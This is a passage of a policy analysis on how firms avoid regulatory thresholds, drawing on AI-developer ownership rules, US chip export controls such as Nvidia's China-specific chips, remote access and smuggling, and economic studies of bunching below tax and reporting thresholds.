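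Regulators also need to know who the owners are. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register and name their beneficial owners, the people or companies that actually hold a stake, even if the share register lists someone else. A private developer would name everyone who holds at least 5% or has done so in the previous five years. A listed developer would name only holders of 50% or more. This difference may exist because American securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves. However, neither rule would require disclosure of a 49% non-voting stake in a listed developer.

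The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that the June draft lacked the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require of large developers. The July bill added them. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that, from January 1, 2027, Illinois bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file.

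These filings miss the most important case, because only developers already classed as large have to make them. The laboratory with a 49% investor never registers, so the regulator never learns about the investor. Extending the filing to every developer above the compute threshold would require little more than a yearly form from each. Developers should also have to report who supplies them with computing free or at a discount, since ownership information alone would not reveal that. Such rules can be hard to sustain politically. Congress required most small American companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, citing the burden.

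New York and Illinois could also treat the laboratory and the data-centre company in the example as one "person" acting in concert, if the two had agreed to train a model together. Their combined revenue would be only $340 million, so the regulator would also have to count the parent's revenue, either as a member of the group or as the data-centre company's owner. A joint project is hard to tell from an ordinary purchase, since every cloud customer cooperates with its provider. Free computing, a share in the model's profits or a say in its design would all be signs of a joint project. A provider worried about being treated as part of one might offer less help to start-ups that need it.

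Courts can also treat companies as one business when they are separate only on paper. Under the integrated-enterprise test in employment law, courts consider whether companies share operations, management, control over staff, and ownership or finances. No single factor is decisive, so a laboratory and a data-centre company with the same managers could count as one business even if their shareholders differed. But courts decide this only after examining the facts in detail, often years after the event, and a developer has to know its duties before it trains a model.

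Piercing the corporate veil, in which a court holds owners responsible for their company's debts, is narrower. It usually requires that the owner ignored the company's separate existence and used the company to commit a fraud or injustice. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected attempts to split up a frontier developer to be obvious, and these doctrines suit that case, where all the pieces have the same owner. They are much less useful against a minority investor that keeps proper accounts, holds no votes and supplies computing power under a signed contract.

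## Cases from export controls on chips and models

Most of the arrangements described so far have commercial explanations, and the AI laws they might get around are light, recent or not yet passed. American export controls on AI chips are much stricter and have been in force since October 2022. A chip above the limits cannot go to China without a licence, and for the first three years the government generally refused one. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had about $17 billion in revenue from China in the year to January 2025, so it had a strong financial reason to stay under the limits. If strict rules push firms to rearrange their business around a threshold, the effect should be visible here.

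The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and has revised them repeatedly as sellers and buyers adapted.

### Chips designed to the limit

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. One concerned what BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

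Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. It also exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the minimum set by the other condition.

About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a version of the faster H100 with the same reduction, followed in 2023. Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test. The avoidance was lawful, and Nvidia's statement is better evidence of motive than anything in the record on AI developers.

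The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the H800's links to other chips, which reduced performance less than slowing its processing would have. Slower links matter much less for small jobs than when thousands of chips train one model together. Even then, engineers could recover much of the lost performance. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, partly by writing low-level code to manage the traffic between chips.

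BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released in October of that year, replaced the link-speed condition with performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Under the new rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip in the strictest category, and so was a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The density test deals with small chips that buyers could combine. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would still cover it. A lighter category, in which a seller at least had to notify BIS, began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of modest density and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

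Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It was therefore just outside both categories.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

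The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing performance, which made it a poor chip for training. But it had the H100's full link speed, which BIS no longer counted, and faster memory, which BIS had never counted. Memory speed matters for answering questions because the chip rereads the model's weights for every token it generates. An H20 can read a model with 70 billion weights stored in 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, and an H100 can read it about 48 times. As reasoning models came to use more computing for answers, the H20 became more valuable than the limits implied.

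In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The government then changed direction, agreeing in August 2025 to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing its presumption of refusing licences for certain chips with case-by-case review.

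One condition of the new policy, set out in the Federal Register, limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. Because the limit applies to the seller's total, splitting orders among many Chinese buyers does not get around it. The buyer must also check its own customers to avoid giving remote access to parties under other restrictions.

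### Renting chips abroad

The 2022 and 2023 rules applied to shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could still use the same chips in another country over the internet. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014.

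The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. An Indonesian telecoms company bought servers containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for around $100 million, for INF Tech, a Shanghai company, to use. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 6.5 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than six times the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk. The chips never had to enter China, and the deal appears to have been legal.

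To close this gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. It lapses if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The Commerce Department instead acted under its existing powers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs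 a licence then. The rule does not classify remote access itself as an export.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Renting that many for a year would cost about $18 million at October's average price. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform roughly 10^25 operations in that year, so a Chinese company just under that limit would need ten years to reach California's threshold. The combined TPP of INF Tech's Blackwell chips would be nearly seven times the limit.

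This threshold differs from those in AI laws because it measures capacity rather than total use, and because it does not depend on price. A company that rents 7,600 H100s for five weeks performs about as many operations as one that rents 760 for a year, but only the first needs a data centre with a licence. The rule covers data centres that "provide" access, so one that gave the computing away, or exchanged it for shares, would apparently still need a licence. In-kind provision therefore does not help a Chinese developer avoid this threshold, whereas it would help an American developer under the FRONTIER Act, which counts amounts "paid or incurred".

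Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources over a network and work as one. It does not add together everything that one customer rents from unrelated companies. The law firm advises its clients to comment on the threshold and on how the rule combines sites. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

The rule has wide exemptions. It does not cover recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, so a data centre has to know what its customer is running to rely on that exemption. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement if the seller reports on the shipments. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access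 to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Most of these companies had relied on BIS's own opinions, so the four years of renting before November 2026 are better evidence that firms used an open route than that they broke a rule. It is not yet known how many will stop, apply for a licence or move below the 12 million threshold.

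### Subsidiaries of restricted companies

A Chinese company can also have a subsidiary buy chips in a country with looser limits. BIS closed that route for AI chips in November 2023 by basing the licence requirement on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Since then, a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company has needed a licence to buy these chips, even if it never sends any to China.

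In January 2025 BIS moved the 2023 requirement into a larger rule on worldwide chip sales, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. This left sellers unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on May 31 that the requirement had never lapsed. It also says that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

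Other restrictions depend on the Entity List, which names companies that American firms cannot supply with specified goods unless they get a licence. Until 2025 a listing covered only the named company, not its separate subsidiaries. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. For those two years suppliers could treat the subsidiaries as ordinary customers for many goods, although the chip limits still applied.

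A company on the Entity List can also sell the affected business. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020, eighteen months after BIS listed Huawei, and said it would keep no shares and take no part in management. Honor could then buy American parts again. US officials reportedly disagreed in 2021 about whether to list Honor too. The Entity List was clearly the reason for the sale, but this is a mild form of splitting because the sale was lawful and Huawei gave up the business.

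On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule that extended the restrictions on listed parties to any company in which they owned at least 50%. The rule added their stakes together, so it would cover a firm in which three listed companies held 20% each. A smaller total stake did not trigger the rule automatically, but it was a warning sign that an exporter had to look into. A listed company that owned 51% of a supplier could therefore remove the supplier from automatic coverage by selling a 2% stake.

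The rule was suspended before anyone could see how companies would respond. The Federal Register (2025) notice suspended it from November 10, 2025, about six weeks after its publication, until November 9, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for two more months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked to the latest round of trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) interprets the American extension as part of the same truce.

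The 50% rule is export control's closest parallel to the affiliate tests in AI laws, but it has produced almost no evidence about how firms behave. It does show that a government may give up an aggregation rule for reasons unrelated to whether the rule works. The ultimate-parent test for chips stayed in force throughout.

### TSMC and Sophgo

A restricted company can also end up with goods ordered by a company that has no visible ownership link to it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a part made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which American rules had barred from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC reported this to the American government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

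The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates that TSMC made more than 2 million of the parts, while Lennart Heim, whose work on compute thresholds is described above, estimates nearly 3 million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two of the parts, so either estimate would be enough for a million chips or more. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

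TSMC could not tell from the design or the paying customer who would use the chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) addressed this by requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or the manufacturer can show otherwise, for instance because the chip has too few transistors. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List the same month. The November 2026 rule makes the presumption harder to overcome for designers in certain countries.

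An AI law could use a presumption in the same way. It could require a cloud company that supplies a very large cluster to one customer to treat the work as training above the threshold until the customer shows otherwise. The companies that have the evidence would then have to gather it. The presumption would also inconvenience every customer with a large, harmless job, as the chip rule inconveniences designers who have nothing to do with Huawei.

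### Smuggling

Redesigning a chip, renting one abroad and selling a subsidiary were all lawful when firms did them, but shipping a restricted chip to China without a licence is a crime. Discussions of whether chip controls work often cover both lawful workarounds and smuggling, although they call for different remedies. Better drafting can address the workarounds, but only detection and punishment will reduce smuggling, because it is already illegal.

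The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It relied on press reports and other indirect evidence because smuggled chips don't appear in customs statistics, and the width of the range matters more than the median. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, 10,000 of them could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for one training run above the American states' threshold. The median would be enough for about 18.

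The Financial Times estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. It based the estimate on sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people involved in the trade. This method is more reliable, but it covers only the sales that reporters could trace.

Prosecutors have proved much smaller amounts than the estimates. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, about 4% of the median estimate for 2024. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent about 400 A100s to China. AppleInsider's *Nvidia's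 chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026) puts another alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. The gap between the convictions and the estimates could mean that investigators catch few smugglers or that the estimates are too high, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is now also under suspicion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, refers to reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone on to China. *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline of the affair, traces the allegation to unnamed sources cited by The New York Times, and nobody has proved it in court.

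Before November 2026, a Singapore data centre could generally buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese customers lawfully, but sending the same chips to China was a crime. The purchase orders would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out where the chips were to tell them apart.

### Model weights as controlled goods

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the first American attempt to control the export of trained models. It covered the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. As Casper and colleagues note, the control applied above 10^26 training operations, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois also chose.

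The Diffusion Rule addressed the sharing of model weights much more directly than any rule in the states' laws, which let a laboratory hand weights to a partner for development without publishing a report. In many cases, it would have regulated the act of sending weights abroad, whatever the price.

The export control on models exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, because a licence can't keep a foreign buyer from something anyone can download. A laboratory could therefore escape the control by publishing its model, but every competitor would then get the model too. The European Commission's exemption for public synthetic data works in the same way.

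The rule never took effect in practice. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the control on model weights. No laboratory had to decide whether to stay below its threshold, so the rule provides no evidence about how developers respond to a compute threshold with heavy obligations.

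Enforcing it would also have been very different from enforcing limits on chips, because model weights can be sent over a network, leaving customs officers nothing to inspect. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which a fast office connection of ten gigabits a second can send in under 15 minutes.

The government resumed controlling models in the summer of 2026, this time without a threshold. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models in June to comply with a Commerce Department directive, and restored it on July 1 after the restrictions ended. The government has since largely let the companies decide which customers to accept.

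Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong if customers do not use them for distillation, while Anthropic limits access from Hong Kong and China. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely links to the Chinese military. Supplying the services was legal, so a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary may not need a licence to buy access to a model that runs on thousands of advanced chips, though it needs one to buy a single such chip. Distillation, which trains another model on the outputs, can partly make up for the missing chips.

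The Atlantic Council compares this with the trade in spyware, software for secretly monitoring phones and computers. Its survey of that market from 1992 to 2024 found vendors setting up subsidiaries in other countries specifically to avoid restrictions at home. One Israeli company, QuaDream, used a foreign subsidiary to keep selling in Europe. The Council recommends rules that follow ownership through the whole chain of resellers and customers, and suggests building on the 50% affiliates rule, which BIS had already suspended when the recommendation appeared.

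### How far the comparison goes

| What firms did | Lawful at the time? | Government's reply | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower links on the A800 and H800 | Yes | New limits, October 2023 | 11 months |
| The H20, just under the new limits | Yes | Licence requirement, April 2025 | About 17 months from the first reports |
| Renting chips abroad | Generally yes | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Four years after the first chip limits |
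| Buying through unlisted subsidiaries | Often yes | 50% rule, September 2025, suspended that November | Two and a half years after Inspur's listing |
| Sophgo's order from TSMC | Not if the chips were for Huawei | Entity List and presumption, January 2025 | Three months after the discovery |

The history of chip export controls quite strongly supports the prediction that, when an AI rule imposes a heavy duty at an exact threshold, a well-advised company will aim just below it, cutting whatever the rule measures while keeping what its customers value. The 2022 chip limits failed in the way that tests requiring several conditions at once usually fail, because a company could escape them by missing one condition. Nvidia deliberately chose to reduce link speed, and a developer under a similar AI rule could just as deliberately choose distillation or donated computing.

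But Nvidia was protecting about $17 billion of yearly sales, whereas complying with SB 53's publication duties probably costs so little that most developers would do it. Export controls are a closer comparison for licences, bans and blocking powers, but no American AI law now in force imposes any of these on developers.

Chip controls also face different opponents than an ordinary AI law would. China's government has a strategic reason to help its companies get chips, and it can retaliate, as its controls on American entities show. An AI start-up in California cannot threaten trade sanctions to make the state suspend its affiliate rule. American courts can also reach the start-up's staff and assets, but they may not be able to reach a foreign smuggling ring. Outright evasion is therefore more common under chip controls than it would be under an ordinary AI law.

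Physical goods are in some ways easier to control than training runs. A regulator can count chips at the factory, limit shipments and find the machines in a warehouse, but a training run leaves only logs and a model file. Nvidia also had to announce its redesigned chips to sell them, so the government learned of them quickly. A developer that stopped its run just short of a threshold would have no reason to tell anyone.

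BIS also has far more freedom to respond than the regulators of AI developers. It issued the November rule without first asking for comments, and the rule took effect three days after it became public. Neither the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act nor California's Department of Technology could lower a threshold that way. But even BIS was slow. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control it the next day. The restriction on the H20 came 16 months later, under a different president.

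## What tax thresholds show about firms that stay below a line

Export controls provide a few well-documented cases of firms rearranging their business around a threshold, most involving very large sums, but these cases don't show how common the practice is. Tax thresholds are better evidence of that, because thousands of ordinary firms are close to each one and file accounts every year. Economists can count how many stay below a threshold and estimate how much they adjust to do so.

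### How economists count avoiders

Small firms are more common than large ones, so the number of firms normally falls smoothly as revenue rises. If many firms cluster just below a threshold and few lie just above it, some have probably adjusted to stay below it. Economists call this clustering "bunching".

To measure it, a researcher sorts firms into narrow bins by revenue, counts them, and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold. The curve estimates how many firms each of those bins would hold if the threshold didn't exist. The researcher then extends the omitted range above the threshold until the firms missing there equal the excess below it, which assumes that firms move but don't disappear. The usual measure is

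b = excess firms below the threshold ÷ average number of firms the curve predicts per bin

Suppose each bin covers €100,000 of revenue and the curve predicts 1,000 firms in each of the three bins below a threshold. The actual counts are 1,050, 1,150 and 1,700, an excess of 900 firms, so b is 0.9. The curve predicts 900 firms in €90,000 of revenue, so firms near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by about €90,000 on average. This average includes firms that made large reductions and firms that made none.

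Counting firms by size can show a cluster just below a tax threshold, but not how the firms got there. A firm might turn away customers, hide sales or move part of its business into a second company, and the cluster would look much the same. A company that splits into two much smaller ones won't appear in the cluster at all, because both are well below the threshold. To tell these responses apart, researchers need other evidence, such as what firms spend on materials or when groups set up new subsidiaries.

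### Splitting companies to pay less tax

Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax (VAT) in April 1989. A firm normally paid 3% of its sales, minus the tax already included in its purchases. Firms with sales below ¥500 million, then about $3.3 million, could use a simpler method that assumed purchases were 80% of sales. This favoured any firm that spent less than that on purchases:

yearly gain = 3% × (value added as a share of sales − 20%) × sales

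Value added is the part of sales that a firm does not spend on taxed purchases. A manufacturer whose value added was 35% of sales gained about ¥2.25 million ($15,000) a year if its sales were just under ¥500 million. If its sales were ¥1 billion, it gained nothing, but it could gain about $30,000 a year by splitting into two companies, each just under the threshold.

Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared the sizes of listed companies and their subsidiaries in 1988 and 1990, using about 15,000 companies in each year and adjusting for changes in industry, age and region. The density of companies at the threshold rose by about 12%, while it fell between roughly ¥560 million and ¥1.08 billion. Companies in most of that range could put their whole business below the threshold by splitting in two.

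Records of 7,619 new subsidiaries support that explanation. Onji estimated that 10.7% to 12.7% of those founded between July 1988, soon after the plan became public, and March 1991 existed because of the tax. Most of the response came within a year and a half of the law taking effect. A gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to motivate firms, since the minimum registration tax for a new company was about $1,000.

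One of Onji's cases is S-Line, a trucking group. In November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house, it set up a subsidiary with the same representative, address and telephone number as an existing one. Together the two had sales of ¥529 million, so a single company would have been over the ¥500 million threshold.

Splitting was common among groups with smaller parents, but Onji found no clear response among those with larger ones, for which $15,000 a year would hardly have mattered. Splitting cost the government about ¥22 billion in 1990, or 3.4% of the revenue it lost by favouring small businesses. Most of the total loss came from firms that were small anyway. In the published version, Onji (2009) suggests that large firms posing as several small ones may be common in other settings too.

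Britain's VAT threshold gives firms a similar reason to stay small. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, used 3.46 million annual records from about 970,000 companies between 2004 and 2015, when the threshold rose from £58,000 to £81,000 of yearly turnover. They estimated that the number of extra companies just below the threshold was 1.361 times the number otherwise expected in a £1,000 band of turnover. This corresponds to an average reduction in turnover of about £1,400, or roughly 2% of the threshold.

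The researchers could not distinguish firms that sold less from firms that hid sales, though they found some signs of misreporting. They also left out companies in VAT groups, so the estimate wouldn't include splitting within a group.

On average, 43% of the companies below the British threshold had registered for VAT anyway. A registered company can reclaim the tax on its purchases, and its business customers can reclaim the tax it charges them, so registering can be worthwhile. An AI developer might likewise publish a safety framework it is not required to publish because large customers ask for one. Counting the firms below a threshold therefore overstates how many are avoiding the duties that apply above it.

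### Avoiding auditors at the same tax rate

AI laws bring disclosure requirements and closer supervision for developers above a threshold, so the best comparison is a tax threshold that brings closer supervision rather than a higher tax rate. Spain has had one since 1995, when it created a special unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same tax rates and reporting requirements, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are generally more experienced.

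Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They found a clear cluster of firms below €6 million. From this they estimate that firms in the affected range reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 (1.6%) on average, and that the firms that moved below that line reduced it by €276,000 to €520,000 (4.6% to 8.7%).

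Most firms did not move below the threshold. The lower of those two figures implies that about two thirds of the firms the curve predicted in the first €100,000 above it were still there. Some probably had nothing to hide, and others could not easily adjust their sales or accounts.

In the same period, Spain taxed profits at a rate five percentage points lower for firms below a separate revenue threshold, which changed over time. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at that threshold, so many firms apparently considered closer monitoring worse than a higher tax rate. This suggests that supervision alone can lead firms to stay below a threshold, which matters for AI laws that rely on audits and inspections. But the Spanish firms were avoiding auditors who might find unpaid tax, and a developer that follows sound safety practices has much less to fear from an inspector.

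The evidence suggests that much of the reduction was only on paper. As firms crossed the threshold, their spending on materials fell sharply as a share of revenue, while their wages rose as a share of revenue. If productive firms had produced less to stay below the threshold, both shares should have risen. The pattern is consistent with firms below the threshold exaggerating their purchases and understating their wages, although Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez caution that it does not prove cause and effect. They also mention anecdotal evidence that some Spanish firms split up.

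The response was strongest in sectors that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturing, and weakest among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Business customers record their purchases, so auditors can check a seller's accounts against its customers' accounts, while a diner who pays cash leaves little to check. Better auditors are therefore a greater threat to a firm whose transactions leave records. A developer that buys computing leaves a similar trail, because both sides record the payment. If the computing is free, there may be no payment to record, and the main evidence is the cloud company's usage logs.

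The published version, by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), reports the same cluster and sector pattern. By 2007 the number of firms above the fixed threshold had risen from about 11,000 to 35,000, while the unit's staff had hardly grown. If an AI threshold stays fixed, its regulator could likewise have to oversee more developers with hardly any more staff.

### The €750 million reporting threshold

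Since 2016, most large economies have required big multinationals to report their revenue, profit, tax, staff and assets in each country to the tax authorities. A company is exempt if its group revenue in the previous year was below €750 million or a near equivalent in local currency. The reports are confidential, and tax authorities use them to decide which companies to examine. This reporting rule is the closest tax parallel to the revenue thresholds in American AI laws, because its threshold is large, covers the whole group, and triggers a duty to disclose.

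*The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) tracks the same 8,542 non-financial companies from 2010 to 2018. Before the reporting requirement took effect, an average of 235 had revenue between 90% and 100% of the threshold that triggers it. Compared with that earlier period, the density in this range was 5.7% higher in 2016, 11.2% higher in 2017 and 21.0% higher in 2018, when the range held about 50 more companies.

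Part of that increase may be ordinary growth, since a fixed group of surviving companies tends to get larger. The share just above the threshold also rose, by about 8%, and Hugger suggests that some of those companies tried to get below the threshold and failed. The fitted-curve method is better evidence because it does not compare one year with another. It showed an excess of 27.6% below the threshold after the reform and none before it.

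Some companies shrank to get below the threshold. Before the reform, just under 19% of the companies in the band below the threshold had been above it the year before, and this share rose to almost 31% in 2017. Half of the companies that moved down had been less than 12% above the threshold. HTC, a Taiwanese electronics maker, fell from 233% of the threshold to 93% after selling much of its business to Google, but it may well have had other reasons for the sale.

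The excess was about five times larger among private companies than among listed ones. It was 20% among companies with low effective tax rates (the share of profit a company actually pays in tax) and 4% among those with high ones. The companies most likely to stay below the threshold were therefore the ones that tax authorities most wanted to examine.

Hugger (2024), in *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, confirmed that some firms stay below the reporting threshold to avoid the rule. Hugger estimated that the true numbers may be about twice as large, because the database covers only around half of the relevant companies. An earlier study by Joshi found no significant sign of this avoidance, which Hugger attributes to looking at too wide a range around the threshold.

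Companies care about crossing the threshold because it can raise their taxes. Hugger estimated that reporting raised effective tax rates by about one percentage point. Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023) compared European multinationals just above and just below the threshold and found a gap of six points. For a company with €750 million in revenue and an 8% profit margin, one point is €600,000 a year and six points is €3.6 million. The higher estimate is probably too high, because low-tax companies that move below the threshold would widen the gap even if reporting changed nobody's tax.

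Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler (2026) found that reporting reduces the total profit that companies above the threshold shift to tax havens but may increase the amount they shift out of high-tax countries. In their model, the extra audit risk depends on the share of a company's profits in havens, so companies that still shift profit do better to take it from high-tax countries.

Publicity had a different effect. In 2021 the European Union announced that companies above €750 million would have to publish some of these figures. According to *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026), companies under more media scrutiny raised their effective tax rates by five to eight points before they had to publish anything. Expected embarrassment was therefore enough to change how well-known companies behaved.

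Others did not comply at all. Romania, the first member state to adopt the public rule, set no dedicated penalty. The Tax Observatory's *Comply, Refuse or Defer* (2026) estimates that only 20% of the 569 non-EU multinationals covered had published a report. A company has no need to restructure if it can ignore the rule without penalty. The New York law has the same problem, because its penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers.

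### Paying people in kind

None of these studies measures companies that received resources from someone else to stay below a threshold. The nearest historical evidence comes from pay rules, where employers replaced cash with goods or services that the rules did not count.

In October 1942 the United States froze most wages to restrain wartime inflation. The executive order defined wages to include bonuses, gifts and payment "in any form or medium whatsoever", but excluded a reasonable amount of insurance and pension benefits. Employers were short of workers and could not raise pay freely, so many offered health insurance instead. About 12 million Americans had hospital insurance in 1940, 32 million in 1945 and 77 million in 1950.

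The wage controls probably sped up the growth of employer health insurance in America, which was already under way. Many historians think the usual account, which credits the controls with creating the system, exaggerates their effect. Hospital insurance plans had been growing since the 1930s, and most of the increase in the 1940s came after the controls ended. In the late 1940s unions won the right to bargain over benefits, and in 1954 Congress wrote into the tax code that employees would not pay tax on their employers' contributions. Free computing for start-ups was likewise common before any law set a spending threshold, so the same caution applies to crediting AI rules with creating it.

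The motive is clearer for British bonuses in the 1980s and 1990s. Employers paid social security contributions on cash but not on most payments in kind, so some City of London firms paid bonuses in gold bars, fine wine and other goods that staff could quickly sell. As the government extended the rules to one type of asset after another, employers switched to new ones. The government later adopted a general test of whether employees could readily convert an asset into cash.

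Cloud credits would usually fail such a test, because the recipient generally can't sell them. A rule aimed at AI developers would instead have to depend on whether the credits replace something the developer would otherwise have bought.

### How tax law prices what nobody paid for

Most tax systems put a value on non-cash payments. In the United States, an employee who receives a taxable benefit generally reports what the benefit would cost from an unrelated seller. If a lawyer drafts a will for a house painter who paints the lawyer's house in return, each has income equal to the market value of the service they received. Organised barter exchanges must report their members' trades to the tax agency because the trades leave no payment for the agency to trace.

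Britain generally taxes employee benefits on what they cost the employer, which can be far less than their market price. In *Pepper v Hart* (1992), teachers at Malvern College paid a fifth of the normal fees for their sons' places. The tax authority wanted to divide the school's total costs among all the pupils. The House of Lords counted only the extra cost of educating those boys, which the teachers' payments covered because the school had places to spare.

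The choice of method would matter a lot for donated computing. The $700 million of credits in the earlier FRONTIER Act example bought about 63 million hours on Nvidia H100s at list price. Electricity for one chip and its share of the server and cooling costs roughly ten cents an hour, or about $6 million for all those hours.

| Way of valuing the credits | Value |
|---|---|
| Face value, at the provider's list price | $700 million |
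| Market price, at October's average of $2.74 an hour | $173 million |
| Extra cost to the provider, if the chips would otherwise be idle | About $6 million |

If a law counted only the provider's extra cost, almost no gift of spare capacity would push a laboratory over the threshold. Market price is the most sensible basis for valuing these gifts, because it measures what the laboratory received.

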